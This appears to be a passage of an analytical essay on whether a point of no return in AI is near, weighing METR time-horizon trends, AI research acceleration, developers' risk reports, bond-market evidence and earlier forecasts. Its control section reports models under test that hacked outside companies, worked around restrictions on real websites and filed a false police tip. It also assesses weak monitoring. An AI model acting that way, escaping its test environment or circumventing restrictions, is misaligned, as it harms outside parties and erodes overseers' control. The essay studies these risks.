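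The estimates have become very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

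The growth rate is better established. After enlarging its task set in January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. If the horizon was 12 hours in early February, it would now be about 35 hours at the slower rate and about 60 at the faster one. These figures are extrapolations, and the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans about 16 months of growth at the faster rate.

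Errors in the human task times affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas METR (2026) had suggested in March that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%.

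In November, METR tried to raise the upper limit of its measurements by adding tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

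If a point of no return were near, we would expect the doubling time to keep shrinking and the gains to spread to judgment. There is some evidence that the doubling time is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and tested them on held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, so an apparent acceleration may come from the measure itself. Evidence that the gains are spreading to judgment is harder to find, as the useless evaluations suggest.

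Toby Ord raised a more basic objection in an interview recorded in July. Even if the trend continues perfectly, he said, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. If AGI needs a horizon somewhere between one month and ten years of human work, that is a 120-fold range, or almost seven doublings. Even with perfect measurements, the date would be uncertain by about two and a half years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. Ord added that AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to mastering it without anyone knowing how many more benchmarks remained.

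The trend in AI time horizons doesn't show how long a horizon is needed to automate coding, so forecasters have to judge that themselves. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called the trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. The same update cut the 80% horizon required for that milestone from three years to one, a judgment based on how impressive Opus 4.6 was, which may have been a sensible correction.

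### Set tasks and real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart badly misrepresents ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compares these with horizons reconstructed from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For the best models on 1 September, the reconstructed 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models properly, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

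Of the several objections Naam answers, the one about impossible tasks is stronger than it may seem, because an 80% threshold is extremely sensitive to them. Suppose that 15% of the jobs users give the model above, with its 12-hour horizon, are impossible for anyone with the information given. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, it must now succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 2.1 hours to about 22 minutes, a factor of nearly six, although the model is no less able. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest presumably comes from the effects of messy work that METR itself describes.

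The internal data do not disprove the METR trend, but they show that a trend on clean tasks is a poor guide to when AI could run a laboratory, which is the ability more relevant to a point of no return. Naam's complaint that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed is also fair, because the most alarming evidence comes from Anthropic.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Lines of code are a crude measure of this speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff surveys are little better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that staff surveys about the speed-up provided little information about the overall risk.

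An experiment can avoid both problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers to use Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, which was easy to score by timing the script. It also compared two models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

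The most ambitious attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and interviewed employees from August to October. Its main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

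METR thinks AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI twice as quickly as last year, but omits the qualification "on well-specified tasks". Training aimed too closely at the benchmarks could also have inflated the figure, as could Anthropic's comparatively slow progress before. The size of the increase also depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic examined the same kind of trend in April, it found that the growth rate had risen 1.9-fold if the change began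 with one model and 4.3-fold if it began with the next.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers cannot check the central judgment, and METR says that much of the hidden material was open to several interpretations. There are still two reasons to take the judgment seriously. First, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which makes wishful reading less likely. Second, Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

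Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out step by step that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each normally contributes half the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2). If algorithms contribute two thirds, the figure is 2.5.
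2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so a threefold improvement needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the present requirement to perhaps ten.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. The match between this figure and the modelled result is weaker support than it looks, because METR gave those informal polls little weight and the result depends heavily on the assumed model. For example, if labour counts for 70% in the model's second step, a threefold improvement needs only 4.8 times the labour. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but the same arithmetic also gives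 the extra labour each further doubling would need when experiments are scarce.

### Does Google DeepMind's evidence conflict with this?

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

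A company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its AI progress much. Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it five times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 68, which is equivalent to having 1.47 times as much labour. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would improve 1.21 times as fast and overall capability only about 1.1 times as fast. An acceleration of 10% could easily fail to show up in a noisy index.

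A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). This seems to conflict with the October explanation of Argon's score, but both can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without accelerating it. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to 70% of its old rate, and AI might have supplied the missing 30%. Kavukcuoglu would then be right about AI's importance, and the index would still rise steadily. But he gave only his view of the causes, not a measured rate of progress, so the interview is weak grounds for discarding the October figures.

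The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, moved its dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Research could be accelerating there but not at Google, since Anthropic may have better internal models for coding, use them more, or have started from a slower trend. Evidence from the two companies would conflict only if both had measured the same thing in the same way, and Anthropic has not published a figure comparable to Google's for human involvement in code changes.

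Evidence that runaway progress had begun would be a speed-up that keeps growing, from twofold to threefold to fivefold, while people contribute less and less. METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent this, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. A single jump in pace is about equally consistent with a growing feedback loop and a one-off gain from good coding agents. Another year of the same measurements would distinguish between these explanations.

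### Whether developers keep their systems in check

Some evidence about control comes from AI companies' own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from less severe misalignment. It acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

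Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was light and relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

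The reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating. Roughly, the risk is the chance that a system is dangerously misaligned, times the chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that safeguards then fail. With invented values of 20%, 2% and 50%, the risk is 0.2%. If new training raises the chance that the system is capable enough to 40% and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 4%. Safety that relies on weak capabilities is lost as they improve, and the other indicators in this section show them improving quickly.

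METR reached a similar verdict on the automation of research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The other evidence about control comes from incidents in the summer of 2026, when models under test at several companies entered real outside systems. Besides the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, there were four such incidents disclosed by Anthropic. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed others.

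Anthropic explained its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Sceptics such as Misra and Crowcroft, who blamed the Hugging Face breach on poor isolation, could make a similar argument here. Both explanations can be true, since engineers' mistakes made the intrusions possible and a more cautious model would have stopped.

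An important test for loss of control is whether operators can correct a problem once they notice it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People could therefore still correct the problem, but they were slow to notice it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) says Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude had submitted to a police site.

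A count of incidents is also a poor measure of the trend. If companies run ten times as many tests with agents, they should expect ten times as many incidents even if the rate stays the same, and closer scrutiny will uncover more of them. It would be more useful to track incidents per million hours of agent activity, how long they went unnoticed, and the share in which the first attempt to stop the agents failed. That share would rise if people were losing control of the agents.

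### The indicators side by side

The likelihood ratios below are judgments about the strength of the evidence, and "near" again means within three years. All the ratios are modest, partly because most of the evidence is about capability and automation, not people's influence over the outcome.

Multiplying the ratios together would move someone who started at 30% to about 37%. The rows overlap, so the total is rough, but it shows where people disagree. Someone who trusts METR's reading of the redacted evidence enough to give the Anthropic row a ratio of 5 instead of 2.5 would end at about 54%.

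| Observation | Favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of about 12 hours in February, doubling about every 131 days since 2023 (METR) | Near | Weakly, 1.3: the finish line is unknown |
| No AI-designed evaluation useful to METR's staff (Newsroom America) | Far | Weakly, 1.3: judgment could improve quickly |
| 80% horizons of about 10 minutes on real work at OpenAI and Google (Naam) | Far | Weakly, 1.3: impossible tasks may lower them |
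| Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI (METR) | Near | Moderately, 2.5: key evidence is secret |
| Steady progress at Google DeepMind, with people involved in about 88% of code changes | Far | Weakly to moderately, 1.5: its chief's later remarks muddy it |
| Low risk from Anthropic's July models, mainly because of limited capabilities (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Far | Very weakly, 1.2: it expires as models improve |
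| Models under test entered outside systems at several companies | Near | Weakly, 1.3: poor isolation explains much of it |

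## What do economic data and market prices show?

AI that transforms civilisation would eventually change the economy, and investors who foresaw this would act early. Economists have therefore looked for early signs in national statistics and government bond interest rates. Neither source measures whether people can control AI, but both cover the whole economy, unlike METR's tests or Anthropic's internal records.

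### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what economic data should show if growth were about to accelerate without limit, then checked the data. Whether growth would accelerate this way depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If people can easily use it in place of other things, they might buy 2.4 times as much and spend 19% more on it. If they can't, they might buy only 1.7 times as much and spend 16% less. So when inputs can easily replace each other, the fastest-growing one earns a rising share of national income. Information capital that grows by 15% a year and earns 4% of national income adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If it earned 40%, it would add 6 points. When inputs can't easily replace each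 other, growth depends more and more on whichever ones remain scarce.

| Series | What should happen before runaway growth | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No, it had slowed |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | No |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | No |
| Prices of capital goods | Fall faster and faster | No |
| Share of spending on goods that are getting cheaper | Rises | No |
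| Capital's share of income | Rises | Yes, slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Yes, slowly |

Wages are on the list because workers could get richer even as their share of income shrank. If their share fell from 60% to 10% while output grew twentyfold, they would still earn more than three times as much as before. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the two series that moved in the direction expected before a singularity were changing so slowly that one would be many decades away.

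Nordhaus published before ChatGPT, so these results don't cover the effects of current AI, but some of the series are easy to update. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

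Income shares look more like what Nordhaus's tests require. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. But the remainder includes the earnings of the self-employed and some taxes as well as income from capital. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus examined it, so AI may not be the main cause.

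Total US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate in Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The upward revision partly reflected investment in AI. This growth is weak evidence of a take-off, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

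Ordinary growth is also weak evidence against powerful AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how fast the economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast only 3.5% a year, because they expected regulation, slow adoption and bottlenecks to hold growth back. The study also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

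If the economists are right, AI could become extraordinarily capable without dramatically changing economic output. Suppose the chance of seeing growth as ordinary as today's is 90% if the point of no return is within three years, and 98% if it is further off. Someone who started with a 30% estimate that it is within three years should then lower that estimate only to 28%.

### Why the prospect of AI should raise interest rates

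Interest rates reflect what people expect, so they could move years before economic output does. The real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation, is the reward for saving. People who expect to become very rich or to die soon have little reason to save. If many people expected either, lenders would demand higher real rates and borrowers would be willing to pay them.

Someone who saves a dollar gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Three things make next year's money less valuable. People are impatient, at a yearly rate ρ (rho). They also expect their consumption to grow at a rate g, and an extra dollar matters less to someone richer. The number θ (theta) measures how quickly it loses value. Finally, they may die during the year, with probability δ (delta). People are indifferent between spending and saving the last dollar when

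(1 + r)(1 − δ) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

For small numbers, this is close to r = ρ + θg + δ, which is the Ramsey rule with the risk of death shown separately. If impatience (ρ) is 1%, θ is 1, growth (g) is 2% and the risk of death (δ) is negligible, the real rate (r) is 3%. If expected growth jumps to 30%, the rate rises to about 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people expect a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 13% by this approximation and 14.5% by the exact formula.

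In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to estimate what bond investors expected of AI. They assumed a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and that if it arrived, it would have a 15% chance of wiping out humanity and would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year. Their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 points. The 30-year real rate in the United States was actually 1.6% at the end of 2022, and they concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years.

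Investors still seemed unconvinced in March 2026. The Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that month, discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

The test is much better at detecting a transformation than a modest risk of extinction. If every investor shared Hubinger's estimate of the risk, about 1% a year, real interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point. That rise could easily go unnoticed, because real rates rose by two points during 2022 alone, an increase that Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

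The evidence for a link between expected growth and real interest rates is reasonable but limited. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared real rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth across 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, though changes in expected growth explained a tenth or less of the variation in rates. At that rate, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would still raise real rates by about 14 points, which would be obvious in market prices. But no country in the data had a growth forecast near 30%, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

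Chow and colleagues had to rely on evidence from individuals to examine how the risk of death affects saving and investment. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they don't show that a shared fear of extinction would move a national bond market.

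Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters for the Ramsey rule, which assumes that richer people value extra money less. Someone in 1900 with all the candles they wanted would still have paid a lot for antibiotics. If AI keeps inventing goods as desirable as antibiotics, people will want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that the prospect of well-behaved AI would not raise rates in this case, though the prospect of extinction still would.

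### What bond yields do when companies release new models

A bond's yield is the return a buyer locks in. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learned something about the pace of AI from each release, yields should have moved.

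Bond yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the falls lasted about six weeks after the release. They tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before it, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and measured yields around those dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on each side. In a 30-day window, the figure was 13%. Another test, which shifted the yields in time, gave 8% and 15%.

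They then divided the releases into two groups using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the first group. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the falls statistically insignificant.

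This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts, since faster AI should raise rates. Read literally, the result means that each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the cuts would total about 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively.

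Neither total is believable. A cut of 1.5 points would remove most of the growth that American forecasters usually expect. A cut of 2.9 points is possible only if investors started with a yearly chance at least that high. That chance alone would have put the real rate near 3% in 2022, well above the actual 1.6%. Other news might have reversed the changes between releases, but more likely the simple model is wrong.

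Economists have offered several alternatives:

- The gains from AI may go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.
- AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of what they gain. Their savings would push rates down even if most people expected to become richer.
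- Faster growth may make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest. Investors would then accept a lower yield. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US default.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. In that model, interest rates rise substantially before it arrives. Maresca has therefore derived opposite movements in rates from different assumptions about who gains from AI.

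Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. The companies in the main study mostly release closed models, so the combined effect of AI news may be smaller than that study's results suggest.

Another reason for caution is that the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, showed no clear reaction to the same releases. If news about AI can move one of the largest bond markets in the world, one would expect it to move Nvidia too. Nvidia's shares are volatile enough to hide an effect, but there is also a serious possibility that the bond market's movements were a coincidence. The study gives some evidence that investors take AI seriously, but hardly any about when they expect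 it to transform the economy.

### What prices can reveal about control

Low real interest rates would be strong evidence against an early transformation if investors were well informed, and they have a financial incentive to be. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by 12%, or about $2 trillion, so anyone who foresaw it could profit greatly. They also note that shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the United States announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, which helped the economist Armen Alchian identify lithium as the secret ingredient. But somebody already knew that ingredient, whereas nobody knows when people will lose control of AI, so investors can't discover it in the same way.

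Even a well-informed investor may be unable to profit from a catastrophe. A bet that rates will rise pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money, so it pays nothing if AI kills everyone overnight. Chow and colleagues answer that a believer can borrow and spend now. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5, so borrowing looks cheap at any rate below 100%. This would work for one household, but households can't borrow without limit at the government's rate. Some people who expect a disaster would also save more in case they survive it.

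Expectations of good and bad outcomes can offset each other in share prices. AI that does what people want could raise companies' profits, whereas extinction would make all shares worthless. Higher interest rates would also reduce what future profits are worth today. Real interest rates have the advantage that the prospect of either great wealth or extinction should push them up.

However, uncertainty about growth and the risk of disasters short of extinction push real interest rates down. When growth is uncertain, one version of the Ramsey rule subtracts half of θ² times the variance of growth. Suppose θ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, which adds 6 points to the rate. If the standard deviation of growth also rises to 17%, the uncertainty term cancels nearly all of that increase. An AI swarm that seized the internet, as Amodei fears, would impoverish people without killing everyone,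 so the prospect would give them a reason to save. Investors could therefore be very worried about losing control of AI while real rates stayed low.

People could also lose control long before the economy shows any sign of it. Suppose the last chance to prevent a disaster passes in 2028, growth stays ordinary until 2035, and the disaster comes in 2040. Output figures would look normal in 2028. The yield on a 30-year bond could already be higher, because investors who foresaw the disaster would demand more. But that yield would depend on the probability of disaster in 2040, so it would be the same whether the last chance to prevent it came in 2028 or 2038.

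## How have earlier dated predictions about AI turned out?

Interpreting benchmark trends and bond yields takes so much judgment that it matters how well the people making dated predictions have judged before.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution rule, set in advance, that states what counts as the event, the deadline, and who decides whether it happened. A prediction that AI will "transform coding" by 2026 has no such rule, so it is hard to prove wrong. Predicting that an AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to having one, because it specifies a score and a competition.

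A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores as follows:

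- If the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- If it doesn't: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Under this rule, always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. A person who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%.

One missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who spread probability over many years. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives in a particular year, a sceptic gives 2%, and a listener trusts them equally. If the year passes without AGI, the listener should still put 45% of their trust in the worried forecaster. After five such years, that share should fall to 27%. If the worried forecaster had said 90%, one year without AGI would have reduced the share to 9%.

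Journalists often miss this distinction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction and then reported that the group had postponed it. In April 2025, when the group published its AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The newspapers had compared 2027, the earlier most likely year, with a new median. A median usually falls later than the most likely year because these forecasts give some probability to much more distant years.

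### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote the story of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected real events to diverge quickly from his story.

Kokotajlo's story diverged from reality less than he feared. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right and lists the exceptions. Two events came earlier than predicted: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 rather than 2025. The predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped Kokotajlo write AI 2027. The story also can't be given a Brier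 score, because it mostly doesn't state probabilities.

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains twenty independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all are right is about 1%. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that AI 2027 follows what he and his coauthors thought most likely on broad points, such as misalignment and government involvement. It also includes specifics they had to invent and considered unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. It is fair to grade the broad points more strictly, but a forecast should identify them in advance. Otherwise, any miss can be excused afterwards as an invented specific.

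AI 2027 follows a fictional company from the AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project graded the first months of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and updated the grades in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
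| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | Too fast |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months among the top US companies | Lead too large |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Too fast |
| AI becomes much more prominent in public opinion | No change in the chosen survey | Too fast |

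The February grading put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take 32 months, and the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The August grading put the pace at 70–90%, but it left out some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress moved closer to the predicted pace.

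The percentage also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the fifteen predictions in the February grading concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method. Still, a measure of pace is meaningful only if events are roughly following the scenario, and without a Chinese national project they may not be.

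Some of the scenario's predictions are for this month. One version of its model implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Naam's reconstruction put the figure at 26.7 hours on 1 September, so it would have to rise more than fourfold in four months. The scenario also had AI speeding up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's October findings at Anthropic imply that AI alone had sped up progress there about 1.8-fold, which is close, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

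### A critique of the model behind the dates

AI 2027 supported its dates with a model of how the time horizon would grow. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized this model, concentrating on a curve to which each of the main forecasters gave about 40% probability. The curve started at an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

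If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. On this curve, AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

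The forecasters needed evidence for the curve's particular shape, even if it was only an approximation over a short period. As titotal allows, one could defend it that way, and the forecasters did switch to another method once the horizon passed a threshold. In the critique, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same eleven data points. They matched the data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland disagreed with much of the critique but accepted parts of it and changed the model.

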